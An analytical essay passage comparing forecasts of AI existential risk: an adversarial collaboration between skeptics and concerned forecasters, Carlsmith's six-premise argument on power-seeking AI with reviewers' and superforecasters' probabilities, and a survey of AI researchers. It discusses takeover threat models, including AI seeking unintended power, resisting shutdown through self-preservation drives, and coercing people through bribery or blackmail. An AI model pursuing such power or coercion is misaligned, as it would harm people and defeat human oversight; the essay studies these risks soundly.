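The groups hardly differ in whether they expect powerful AI, but their estimates of how dangerous it would be differ by a factor of about 170. The calculation is rough, but no reasonable correction would make the factor small. If the disagreement were about how capable a machine must be to count as intelligent, using the same standard should have removed most of it.

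Participants also estimated when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, defined as dominating people at least as thoroughly as people dominated other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics, three of whom answered "never".

When Rosenberg and colleagues asked why AI would take so long to gain control after surpassing people at nearly everything, the skeptics gave several reasons:

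- **Leftover tasks.** Self-driving cars mastered most driving quickly and then struggled for years with rare situations. A machine that beats people in 95 percent of domains may likewise depend on them for important work in the other 5 percent.
- **Robotics.** Physical skills that come easily to people, such as handling objects, are often harder for machines than chess or algebra. Control over the physical world may therefore come much later than cognitive ability.
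- **Data.** AI may run out of useful text to learn from. Two skeptics said that they would reconsider if AI could learn from sensory data as people do.
- **Deployment.** Powerful AI might cost too much, or societies might decide not to use it. The median skeptic gave a 20.4 percent chance that people will develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4 percent in the concerned group.

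The two groups may have given these answers with different machines in mind. The definition covers only cognitive work, and it sets a minimum level of ability but no maximum. A skeptic could be nearly certain of powerful AI while picturing a system that is brilliant at office work but can't do physical work and has a few odd weaknesses. Someone in the concerned group might picture a machine that passes the 95 percent mark on its way to surpassing people at everything.

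But the difference remains without the phrase "powerful AI". One can still ask how many years will pass between the day AI beats people in 95 percent of cognitive domains and the day it no longer needs them for anything. The concerned group's answers suggest a short interval, while the skeptics' answers suggest a long one, probably centuries. The skeptics' long interval is a prediction, and so are their reasons for it. Quentin, a concerned participant, replied to the point about robotics that an AI could get people to act for it, by bribery or blackmail if necessary. Someone who accepts that will expect physical skills to matter less, however they define intelligence.

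Three participants debated the length of this interval. Kim, a skeptic, argued that books, trucks and computer chips all helped people produce more of the same without causing explosive growth. Kim added that AI companies could already hire many more clever people if they thought it was worth the cost, so adding artificial researchers at a similar price might not speed things up much. Xander, from the concerned group, replied that artificial researchers would be far cheaper, and that people could copy them instead of waiting 20 years for each new human researcher to grow up. Dean, another skeptic, answered that data centers take years to build and that chipmakers probably couldn't increase their output of AI chips even fivefold. These arguments don't depend on the meaning of "AGI", though all three participants used the term.

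The shared forecast is that powerful AI will probably exist by 2100, but it doesn't specify when. Someone who expects it in 2090 has little reason to fear a catastrophe by 2100. Different expectations about timing could therefore explain part of the difference in risk estimates, but not why the median skeptic expects humans to remain in charge for 350 years after 2100.

The dates are less solid than the forecasts of powerful AI because "displaced" is vague. Some skeptics thought that humans and AI might gradually merge, which would make it hard to say who had displaced whom. Others might disagree about whether people who freely follow excellent advice from machines are still in control. Some of the 405-year gap may therefore come from different readings of the word, although the difference in risk estimates doesn't depend on that question.

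### Changing what counts as a catastrophe

The definition of existential catastrophe was so narrow that a disaster would not have counted if a few hundred thousand people survived and rebuilt within a million years. If that explained the skeptics' low estimates, a broader definition should bring the groups' forecasts closer together. Participants also forecast the chance that AI would kill more than 60 percent of humanity within five years, and the chance of a wider set of harms. These included extinction, a fall in population to less than half the 2023 level, and average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10 in the median country, where it was about 5.7 at the time.

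| Outcome | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 (final estimates) | 0.12% | 20% |
| More than 60 percent of people killed, by 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Any of the wider harms, before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Any of the wider harms, 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Any of the wider harms, 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Any of the wider harms within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Lowering the threshold for catastrophe to the death of 60 percent of humanity shrinks the ratio between the two groups' estimates from more than 160 to 32. But the gap grows from about 20 percentage points to 31, because the concerned group's estimate rises too. Skeptics' estimates evidently depend partly on the expectation that remote communities would survive, but that doesn't explain most of the disagreement.

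The definition of "cause" doesn't explain much of the disagreement either. Blake thought AI would become so involved in everything that almost any disaster short of an asteroid strike would count as AI-caused under the panel's rule. Even on that broad reading, Blake put the chance of AI causing the death of 60 percent of humanity at 1.5 percent.

When the question covers the wider harms over a thousand years, the two groups nearly agree. This is the study's strongest support for the view that people talk past each other, since a skeptic and a concerned participant could both say that AI has about a one in three chance of going badly wrong. People who discuss AI risk without giving a date could easily miss this agreement. James, a skeptic, said that his view would be "substantially different" for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century.

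The two groups would still expect different futures. The concerned group puts nearly all the danger before 2100, and the skeptics put most of it after. For this century, the skeptics' medians for the separate outcomes suggest that they worried mainly about low life satisfaction, for example under a surveillance state, while the concerned group worried mainly about extinction. Two groups can therefore give similar totals for a broad category while expecting very different events. The choice of outcome and date changes how large the disagreement looks, but much of it remains even when both are precise.

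### Goals and means

Rosenberg and colleagues think that much of the remaining disagreement is about how often advanced AI would develop goals that give it a reason to kill everyone. Skeptics saw such goals as a small part of the enormous range of possible goals. Gus thought that a machine might just as well pursue pure mathematics, and gave a 15 percent chance that a superintelligent AI would seek human extinction. Gus's initial overall estimate was only 0.5 percent, so most of Gus's optimism must have had other sources. Other skeptics argued that violence and deception have drawbacks for a machine too, and that AI trained on human data would probably pick up human values.

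The concerned group relied on instrumental convergence. They also worried that an AI might learn a safe-looking goal in training and pursue a different one in new situations, and that it might kill people as a side effect of using the Earth's resources. Stella added that someone will eventually give a highly capable system a goal with no limits, and that safe systems may be too restricted to stop that system.

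Blake made an argument very close to Melanie Mitchell's. Blake wrote that a being with a magnificent understanding of the world would hardly rampage around the universe "like some digital T-Rex", and that assuming otherwise was the "fallacy of dumb superintelligence". A moderator replied that exploring the universe or creating beauty also takes energy, and that an AI with noble purposes might still kill everyone by cooling the planet to suit its data centers. Blake accepted that this was possible but thought that an AI might need only a quiet place and a few solar panels. The discussion had moved from what a superintelligence is to how many of the things it might want would require resources that people need.

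In another exchange, a verbal dispute gave way to a substantive one. Eve, a skeptic, argued that engineers use regularization, a training technique that favors small and simple solutions. In Eve's view, a real paperclip machine would be told to make plenty of clips within a limited time and budget, so a quadrillion clips would score worse than a billion. The machine might steal or evade taxes, but it would have no reason to consume the world. Wesley, from the concerned group, cited research on power-seeking, and Eve objected that it never mentioned regularization. Wesley answered that the results also cover agents whose reward levels off, which was what Eve had described. They still disagreed about how machines would behave. Eve saw a fundamental difference between a machine that takes harmful shortcuts and one that ends the world, while Wesley thought the same behavior would become catastrophic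 in a sufficiently powerful system.

The groups made more progress on how hard it would be to kill everyone. Skeptics such as Claire compared people to ants, which humans mostly leave alone because exterminating them would take so much effort. Pascal, a concerned participant, asked whether it would matter if an AI could exterminate people with less than 0.1 percent of its resources. Flint said it would, and Claire thought it might. Pascal then estimated that if AI made the world economy grow by 15 percent a year for 30 years, without radical new technology, extermination would probably still take too large a share of the AI's resources. At 30 percent a year, the economy would grow to more than 2,000 times its original size, and the share could well be small enough. Both sides had found a quantity that would change their minds, and it measured an AI's power rather than its intelligence.

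### Society's response and trust in theory

Skeptics expected people to notice trouble and react. James thought AI experts underestimated the value of "very good but not perfect guardrails", and Blake thought they underestimated humanity's instinct for self-preservation. Concerned participants answered that companies have strong incentives to move fast and that the leading laboratories were skipping safety measures they could easily take. The reaction to GPT-4 changed the estimates of three concerned participants, making this one of the few subjects on which events visibly changed estimates.

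Many of these arguments reflected a difference in how people reason about unprecedented events. Teshi, a concerned participant, described it as a choice of default. Skeptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while concerned participants do the same with the things that must go right for humanity to survive. With five steps at 50 percent each, the skeptics' method gives about a 3 percent chance of extinction, and the concerned group's gives about a 3 percent chance of survival. Two people could therefore agree on every definition, and even on many of the individual probabilities, and still reach very different estimates of the risk.

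On a call with Blake, Wesley compared humanity to the driver of a car with a jammed accelerator, who has avoided a crash so far but will not avoid one forever. Blake accepted the comparison up to a point, but said that predicting extinction by 2100 is like predicting that the car will crash between mile 1 and mile 1.1. It seemed suspicious to Blake that this short stretch happened to coincide with our own lifetimes.

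The two sides also trusted different people. For the skeptics, the most informative question about 2030 was whether superforecasters would come to see a risk of at least 5 percent. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. The median skeptic would learn nothing from those researchers changing their minds. The question about alignment researchers was also the worst at reducing disagreement, since the median pair should expect to disagree by about 10 percent more once they knew the answer. Rosenberg and colleagues see this as a sign that the disagreement extends beyond facts about AI.

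### One question, several readings

Participants read the crux questions differently despite the careful wording. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that a question like "What is the risk if this happens?" can be about what the event itself would cause or about what kind of world the event would be a sign of. For example, a strict new law might reduce the danger but also be evidence that something frightening had led to it. The researchers believe most participants answered in the second way.

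People also imagined different events when they read the same question. James thought an AI might pass METR's test with a "Yes, but only barely", and Blake would have given a much lower probability if the question had required an AI to do these things unprompted in the real world. Someone who pictures an AI defying a government will react much more strongly to a "yes" than someone who expects a technicality. They might react alike if they both saw the same event, so some of the measured disagreement about cruxes could be verbal.

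Two members of the concerned group gave opposite answers to a question about economic growth, at least partly because they interpreted the growth differently. Participants estimated the risk of catastrophe if world output rose by 15 percent or more in a single year by 2070, and if it didn't. Vincent took such growth as a sign of very powerful AI, and put the risk at 60 percent with it and about 14 percent without it. Stella noticed that the small print excluded anything produced by AI outside human control, and so took the growth to mean that people had learned to control powerful AI. Stella put the risk at 1 percent with it and about 20 percent without it.

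Conditional forecasts were also unstable. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk if AI caused two escalating disasters by 2030 was 37 percent in quick answers, but 17 percent when they considered the question for about an hour. This weakens the ranking of the cruxes more than it weakens the main result, which doesn't rely on conditional forecasts.

The small sample also makes the rankings less reliable. When Rosenberg and colleagues repeatedly drew new groups of 11 from the original participants, they found that much of the order was noise, especially among the skeptics. The institute had also recruited people whose forecasts of catastrophe were below 1 percent or above 10 percent, so it largely determined the size of the gap in advance, and the study can't show how common either view is. The agreement about powerful AI is more reliable than the size of the groups might suggest.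 Each group's median probability that nobody will develop it by 2100 fell within the middle half of the other group's answers, so the agreement doesn't depend on one or two unusual people.

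## Carlsmith's six premises: where reviewers part ways

The two groups in the adversarial collaboration agreed that powerful AI would probably arrive but disagreed about what would follow. Breaking the argument for risk into steps and asking everyone for a probability at each one helps locate such a disagreement more precisely. Joe Carlsmith (2021) divided the argument into six premises and assigned a probability to each in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for Open Philanthropy. Twelve reviewers and 21 superforecasters later gave their own probabilities.

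Carlsmith's argument is useful for testing whether definitions explain the disagreement, because it hardly uses the disputed words. He calls abilities like planning, learning and communicating "intelligence" for convenience, but adds that "very little will rest on the term" and invites anyone who dislikes it to substitute the list of abilities. He has more or less applied Chalmers's method of elimination in advance. He also says that by "intelligence" he doesn't mean the ability to achieve objectives, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition, so in his usage a machine can be intelligent without having goals.

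### Systems that plan and understand power

In place of superintelligence, Carlsmith uses three properties:

- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion.
- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
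- Strategic awareness: its model is good enough to represent what would happen if it gained or kept power over people.

Carlsmith calls a system with all three properties an APS system (advanced, planning, strategically aware). The Go program AlphaGo plans in this sense, but it models only the board, so it lacks strategic awareness. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't count as a planner unless it chooses its words to further some objective.

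An APS system need not be superintelligent; it could be better than anyone at hacking and persuasion but bad at surgery. Carlsmith deliberately sets the bar low enough to include some systems that might not be very threatening, because he doubts that any capability threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger. People use "AGI" in too many ways, including one he lists that amounts to "you know, the big AI thing", so he avoids the term.

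The argument concerns one kind of failure, in which a system seeks power that its designers didn't intend it to have because something is wrong with its objectives. All six premises are about the period up to 2070, and each one after the first assumes that the earlier ones are true. These are Carlsmith's probabilities from April 2021:

1. *Timelines.* It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems (65 percent).
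2. *Incentives.* There are strong incentives to build and deploy them (80 percent).
3. *Alignment difficulty.* It is much harder to build APS systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40 percent).
4. *High-impact failures.* Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, causing more than about $1 trillion of damage between them (65 percent).
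5. *Disempowerment.* The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40 percent).
6. *Catastrophe.* This loss of power is an existential catastrophe (95 percent).

Because each probability is conditional on the premises before it, the chance that all six are true is their product:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051

Carlsmith's main doubt about the second premise is that collections of specialized systems might handle most tasks without forming an APS system. On the third, he thinks training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot. He gives the fifth only 40 percent because damage of $1 trillion, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from humanity losing control of its future.

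Carlsmith treated all these numbers as tentative. His overall probability ranged from about 0.1 percent with optimistic inputs to about 40 percent with pessimistic ones, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised that estimate to more than 10 percent.

### Twelve people, one set of definitions

Open Philanthropy asked philosophers, forecasters, AI safety researchers and others to review a draft. Carlsmith's *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* collects their answers and summarizes their objections. All the reviews except Levinstein's appeared before ChatGPT, so the table shows what the reviewers thought at the time. All figures are percentages.

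| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85 | – | 95 | – | – | 95 | over 77 |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
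| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 2 |
| Anonymous 1 | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Anonymous 2 | over 99 | 50 | – | over 80 | far below 1 | far below 0.1 | below 0.001 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |

Soares answered a shorter version with three premises, the last of which covers failures, disempowerment and catastrophe together.

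The highest total is almost four million times the lowest, although every reviewer had the same definition of the system, the same outcome and the same date. How likely reviewers thought APS systems were is a poor guide to how worried they were. Anonymous 2, an academic computer scientist, was almost certain that people would be able to build APS systems by 2070 but gave the second-lowest total. Thorstad thought the systems were more likely than Carlsmith did but gave the lowest total.

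### Dividing a gap between two people

With numbers for every premise, we can work out how much each contributes to the distance between two totals. Suppose one person's probabilities are a₁ to a₆, with product A, and another's are b₁ to b₆, with product B. The ratio A/B is the product of six smaller ratios, one for each premise. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

ln(A/B) = ln(a₁/b₁) + ln(a₂/b₂) + … + ln(a₆/b₆)

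A premise's share of the gap is its term divided by the sum. For example, if two people differ by a factor of 2 on one premise and 8 on another, their totals differ by a factor of 16. The factor of 2 is one doubling and the factor of 8 is three, so the premises account for a quarter and three quarters of the gap. Subtracting percentages would be less useful, because the effect of changing one premise would then depend on which others had already changed.

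Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and AI safety researcher, and Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, are useful to compare because both answered all six questions and reached very different conclusions.

| Premise | Kokotajlo | Garfinkel | Ratio | Logarithm | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 77% | 30% | 2.57 | 0.94 | 20% |
| Incentives | 90% | 80% | 1.13 | 0.12 | 3% |
| Alignment difficulty | 75% | 15% | 5.00 | 1.61 | 34% |
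| High-impact failures | 90% | 50% | 1.80 | 0.59 | 13% |
| Disempowerment | 95% | 30% | 3.17 | 1.15 | 25% |
| Catastrophe | 98% | 75% | 1.31 | 0.27 | 6% |
| Product | 43.5% | 0.4% | 108 | 4.68 | 100% |

(The shares add up to 101 because of rounding.) Kokotajlo's stated total was 65 percent, about 1.5 times the product of his premise probabilities. That extra factor doesn't belong to any premise, and it accounts for about 8 percent of the gap between the two stated totals.

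Timelines explain a fifth of this gap, and alignment difficulty explains the largest share. If Kokotajlo and Garfinkel had disagreed only because they were picturing different machines, like Ana and Ben in the earlier example, the one picturing the more powerful machine should have thought it less likely to arrive and more dangerous if it did. But Kokotajlo gave the higher probability on all six premises. Picturing different machines can't produce that pattern by itself, and would more likely have hidden some of their disagreement than created it.

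Kokotajlo's median date for APS systems was 2030. He thought much of other people's optimism depended on warning shots, meaning early accidents alarming enough to make people change course. He also thought there were many ways the world could fail to get a suitable one.

Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* contains Garfinkel's reasons and Carlsmith's replies. Garfinkel was uneasy about describing AI systems in terms of "objectives", because the word suggests a single-minded agent that will do anything to succeed. A human couch potato makes plans and understands what power is, but mostly stays at home and plays video games. If we think of building an artificial couch potato as choosing a set of objectives that balance out, it sounds like strapping thousands of rockets to an object so precisely that it stays put. Garfinkel doubted that real couch potatoes depend on such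 a balance, and thought it might be fairly easy to select for unambitious behavior.

Carlsmith answered that even a couch potato would do a few jumping jacks for a billion dollars, so it does seek power when that takes little enough effort. He thought the hard part was building a couch potato that also outperforms humans at science, hacking and strategy, since such a system might gain many kinds of power with little effort. But he conceded that plenty of excellent scientists are rather like couch potatoes in other respects, and that it isn't hard to imagine making them better at science without making them seek more power. The argument started with an objection to a word, but the question left open was how ambition changes as ability grows.

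### The two ends of the table

The highest total comes from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. He explains it in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. In the three-premise version, Carlsmith assigned probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, while Soares assigned 85, 95 and 95 percent. By the same method, timelines account for just under 10 percent of the gap between their totals, alignment difficulty for 35 percent, and the chance that deployed systems then cause a catastrophe for 55 percent.

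Soares expected alignment to be too hard to solve in the time between one team having a sufficiently capable system and somebody deploying one, though he didn't expect it to be the hardest problem humanity has ever faced. Carlsmith expected that period to include years of useful work on real systems. They also disagreed about how people would react to danger. Soares thought the last stage before disaster would be more like *Catch-22* than *Saving Private Ryan*. For example, a team might find its AI drawing up plans to kill all humans and just retrain it until the plans stopped appearing. Carlsmith thought a laboratory chief who saw such a plan would be much more alarmed, and that public fear of strange new technology could help, as it has held back nuclear power and human cloning.

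The philosopher David Thorstad, the least worried reviewer, gave alignment difficulty a probability of one in a thousand and disempowerment one in two hundred. Alignment difficulty accounts for 48 percent of the gap between Thorstad's product and Carlsmith's, and disempowerment for 35 percent. Thorstad wanted a stronger positive argument for instrumental convergence, and later raised five challenges, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, to mathematical results that people cite to support instrumental convergence. One of the models Thorstad criticizes is by Soares and a co-author, so the most and least worried reviewers disagree about what that mathematics shows.

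### Superforecasters and the trillion-dollar disaster

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked 21 superforecasters the same questions. It classed ten of them as AI experts. They answered alone in September 2022, then could challenge one another on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined in. Everyone could make a final revision in May 2023. The last column divides up the gap between Carlsmith's 2021 estimates and the May 2023 medians.

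| Premise | Carlsmith, April 2021 | Superforecasters, September 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% | −6% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% | −4% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% | −12% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% | 30% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% | 65% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% | 27% |
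| Product | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 100% |
| Stated total | 5% | 0.3% | 1% | |

The first three shares are negative because the superforecasters gave those premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did. Their medians imply a 42 percent chance that people will be able to build APS systems, will want to, and will find safe ones much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive. Carlsmith's figure was 21 percent.

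Multiplying the probabilities of the first four premises gives the chance that misaligned AI does $1 trillion of damage by 2070. Carlsmith and the superforecasters nearly agree on this chance, at 14 percent and 10 percent respectively. They differ much more on the chance that humanity permanently loses power, which is 5.4 percent by Carlsmith's numbers and 0.5 percent by the superforecasters'. Most of the gap is therefore about whether people would recover from such a disaster.

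The superforecasters' stated total of 1 percent is almost five times the product of their medians. The two figures can differ because the person with the median estimate on one premise may have an extreme estimate on another. Carlsmith's estimate was 25 times the superforecasters' when comparing products, but five times theirs when comparing stated totals. Between September and May, the product of the superforecasters' medians fell by about three quarters, while their stated total tripled.

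Carlsmith revised his view only a little after seeing the results. He hadn't found the written arguments very persuasive, and he was unsure how far to defer to forecasters on long-range questions, where they have less of a track record. He was least inclined to defer on the sixth premise, which he considered largely philosophical.

### When losing power is not a catastrophe

The superforecasters' median for the sixth premise, which concerns whether it would be bad for AI to permanently disempower humanity, was only 40 percent. This accounts for 27 percent of their gap with Carlsmith.

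In September 2022, before the superforecasters conferred, 11 of the 21 gave the premise a probability of at least 75 percent, 8 gave it 20 percent or less, and 2 were in between. The median was 20 percent among those whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts and 95 percent among the rest. With answers this divided, the high and low forecasters may well have interpreted the premise differently.

Reviewers could disagree about whether losing power to AI would be an existential catastrophe because they define the term differently or because they expect the systems to act differently, for instance to look after people or let them starve. They could also value the same outcome differently. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who gave the premise 50 percent, thought that systems nobody had managed to correct would probably be only subtly misaligned and might have better values than humans. Christian Tarsney,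 at 80 percent, found it plausible that people ought to have handed over power willingly. Two people who shared a definition and expected the same future could still disagree about how much had been lost.

Carlsmith used the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He considered the idea that all sufficiently intelligent systems would converge on good goals because those goals are right, and rejected it for much the same reasons as Häggström. For example, a program built to lose at chess doesn't start trying to win as it gets smarter. Carlsmith left open whether humans should eventually share power with AI, but thought that if they did, it should be by informed choice.

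Third, people may have understood "disempowerment" differently. Garfinkel thought this concept most needed clarification, and asked whether humanity loses its power in the world of Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, where computer copies of human minds take over. Carlsmith replied that it depends on whether the copies count as human and on how intentional the change was. He considered it an edge case if the change came about through a long series of voluntary trades that most people would have rejected on reflection. Anonymous 2 gave the sixth premise a probability far below 0.1 percent, but the summary of the reviews suggests that this reviewer may have misread the premise.

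Even if the superforecasters accepted Carlsmith's 95 percent, the product of their probabilities for the six premises would rise only from 0.2 to 0.5 percent, still a tenth of his.

### Where definitions still matter

The superforecasters also gave median probabilities of 12 percent that AGI will exist by 2043, 40 percent by 2070 and 60 percent by 2100. They had given APS systems 80 percent by 2070. The two thresholds differ, since an APS system needs to excel only at some tasks, whereas respondents to the AI Impacts surveys gave very different answers for two descriptions with nearly the same meaning. Carlsmith notes that the superforecasters' two forecasts are compatible, but leaves open whether the difference in meaning is large enough to justify a factor of two.

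Assuming AGI by 2070, the superforecasters gave a 6 percent chance that loss of control over it will wipe out humanity or drastically curtail its future by 2200. For APS systems, dividing their stated total of 1 percent by their 80 percent for timelines gives about 1.3 percent by 2070. AGI is the more demanding threshold, so one would expect the higher risk, but the AGI question also allows an extra 130 years. Two people could quote 1 percent and 6 percent from the same forecasters and appear to disagree.

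A lower threshold for what counts as an APS system might also explain part of the pattern in the premises. If the superforecasters pictured a rather weak system, they would think it more likely to arrive and less likely to end in disaster. But a stronger definition would then lower their probability for the first premise, raise their probabilities for the later ones and leave the overall probability roughly unchanged, as with Ana and Ben.

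One superforecaster did find a definition important enough to answer every question twice, once for each of two senses of "strategic awareness". Carlsmith averaged the two sets of answers because including both was distorting the median. The averages are 91.5 percent for timelines, 89 for incentives, 49 for alignment difficulty, 0.054 for high-impact failures, 29 for disempowerment and 78 for catastrophe, and the average total is 0.1 percent. These averages limit how much the definition can have mattered. Neither forecast for high-impact failures can have been above about 0.11 percent, since the other can't have been below zero. Neither total can have been above about 0.3 percent, allowing for rounding, so this person was far less worried than Carlsmith in either sense of the term.

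Garfinkel and Carlsmith found that they meant different things by "planning". For Garfinkel, a system plans when it uses a simulation to improve its policy, the rule it follows to turn inputs into actions. For Carlsmith, it plans when it chooses actions by predicting their effects, even if the rule never changes. So Garfinkel denied that a simple network with fixed connections could plan, and Carlsmith thought it could. Although they disagreed, at least partly, about the meaning of a word, both gave 80 percent to the second premise, which depends most directly on how useful planning is. But Garfinkel suspected that the difference helped explain why they found different considerations persuasive later in the argument.

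Soares warned that some of his apparent disagreement with Carlsmith might come from using a different concept. He had in mind systems that could think long and deeply enough to reach "the Scary Stuff", such as microscopic machines that could kill everyone at once. That is more demanding than outperforming humans at a few important tasks, so, other things being equal, Soares should have given a lower probability than Carlsmith for such systems by 2070. But Soares's estimate was 85 percent and Carlsmith's was 65 percent. If they used the same definition, they would probably disagree even more about timelines. Carlsmith noticed this and said he was open to a bet.

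Carlsmith acknowledged that people who disagree about one of his premises may be interpreting it differently. He thought the probability of permanent disempowerment by 2070 was less ambiguous, but Garfinkel's trouble with "disempowerment" suggests that even this figure is less clear than Carlsmith hoped. The ambiguity is mostly about the outcome rather than about what makes a machine intelligent.

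### Does multiplying make the answer too low?

Several reviewers objected to the whole procedure. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute where Soares works, named the problem the "multiple stage fallacy": splitting almost any event into enough steps and multiplying their probabilities can make it look unlikely. Carlsmith describes three ways this can happen. People may not fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true. They may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise lowers the final probability. And a catastrophe could happen even if a premise is false, for instance if somebody without strong incentives builds a dangerous system out of curiosity.

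An example shows how much the first mistake can matter. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careless or careful about AI, and each of three safeguards has a 90 percent chance of failing in a careless world and a 10 percent chance in a careful one. Taken separately, each safeguard has a 50 percent chance of failing.

Multiplying the separate chances: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

Counting the two worlds properly: 0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 0.365

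The correct answer is almost three times as high, because the first failure is evidence that the world is careless and that the other safeguards will fail too.

Some superforecasters gave total probabilities that didn't match the product of their answers on the six premises. One person's answers multiply to about 0.007 percent, but they gave the total as 5 percent. Another's multiply to 0.4 percent, with a stated total of 15 percent. A third person's multiply to roughly 0.0002 percent, with the total given as "20% or around 0%". These people either didn't believe their own estimates for the premises or didn't treat the premises as conditional on one another.

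Soares argued that survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right, so the argument should list those things instead. Eli Lifland, a forecaster, made a similar point by comparing the problem to a board game, in which good players think about which positions they could win from. Lifland argued that the world is safe only once no one will deploy a system that disempowers humanity. In his view, Carlsmith's premises make it too easy to think about one system at a time and forget how many people might build one.

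Carlsmith replied in the report that using fewer premises is also risky, because it can hide how many things a conclusion depends on. He also rewrote the argument twice, once with three premises and once as a list of ways to avoid disaster, and kept his overall estimate at about 5 percent each time. He admitted that this was a weak check, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

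The objection affects how much of the gap between forecasts is attributed to each premise, as well as the totals. The superforecasters' 5 percent for disempowerment is supposed to assume that alignment has proved much harder than building dangerous systems, that people have deployed them anyway, and that the damage has already passed $1 trillion. Anyone who answered for the more orderly world they expected would have given too low a number. That premise contributes more than any other to the superforecasters' gap with Carlsmith, so some of the gap may come from how hard it is to imagine such a world.

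## A survey of 111 AI experts: tools or agents

Carlsmith's definition of the dangerous systems includes planning, so a reviewer who expected AI to remain a tool could express that view only indirectly, for example by giving a low probability to the premise about incentives. Field asked AI experts about that view directly, along with several other questions that tend to divide people who worry about AI from people who don't.

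Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10 percent) responded. Of the respondents, 66 percent were academics and 16 percent worked in industry. Only about 9 percent were safety researchers, and most of those came from the Cambridge AI safety fellowship that supported the survey.

The survey defined AGI for all respondents as AI systems that are "better at STEM research than the best human scientists" and may have other advanced abilities too. To find out what skeptics object to, Field used a language model to extract the main objections from 42 earlier interviews with AI researchers, then turned them into nine statements. Respondents rated each one from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

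| Statement (shortened) | Share who agreed | Safety researchers, mean | Academics, mean | Industry, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that matters | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
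| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Only two of the nine statements mention AGI, so the shared definition applied only to those. Even with that definition, the answers to those two were about as spread out as the answers to the other seven. Most of the other seven use looser terms, such as "future AIs", "our AIs" or "advanced AI". When respondents judged whether we can always turn AIs off, some may have pictured a chatbot and others a machine that outperforms the best scientists. One respondent complained that people wrongly assume warnings about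 catastrophe are only about large language models.

### The two clusters

Field found that some of these beliefs tend to go together. His diagram of the strongest connections links two answers if their correlation is at least 0.25 and unlikely to be due to chance. People who thought future AIs would be tools also tended to want AGI soon and to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn AIs off. Field calls this view "AI as controllable tool". The opposing view, "AI as uncontrollable agent", is that self-preservation drives will emerge and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

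The clusters are groups of beliefs, not people. The same correlations would appear if respondents were spread evenly between the two views, with most of them somewhere in the middle. A correlation of 0.25 is also fairly weak, because one answer accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in the other. Many respondents must have held a mix of the two views. For example, 43 percent agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77 percent agreed that researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20 percent agreed with both.

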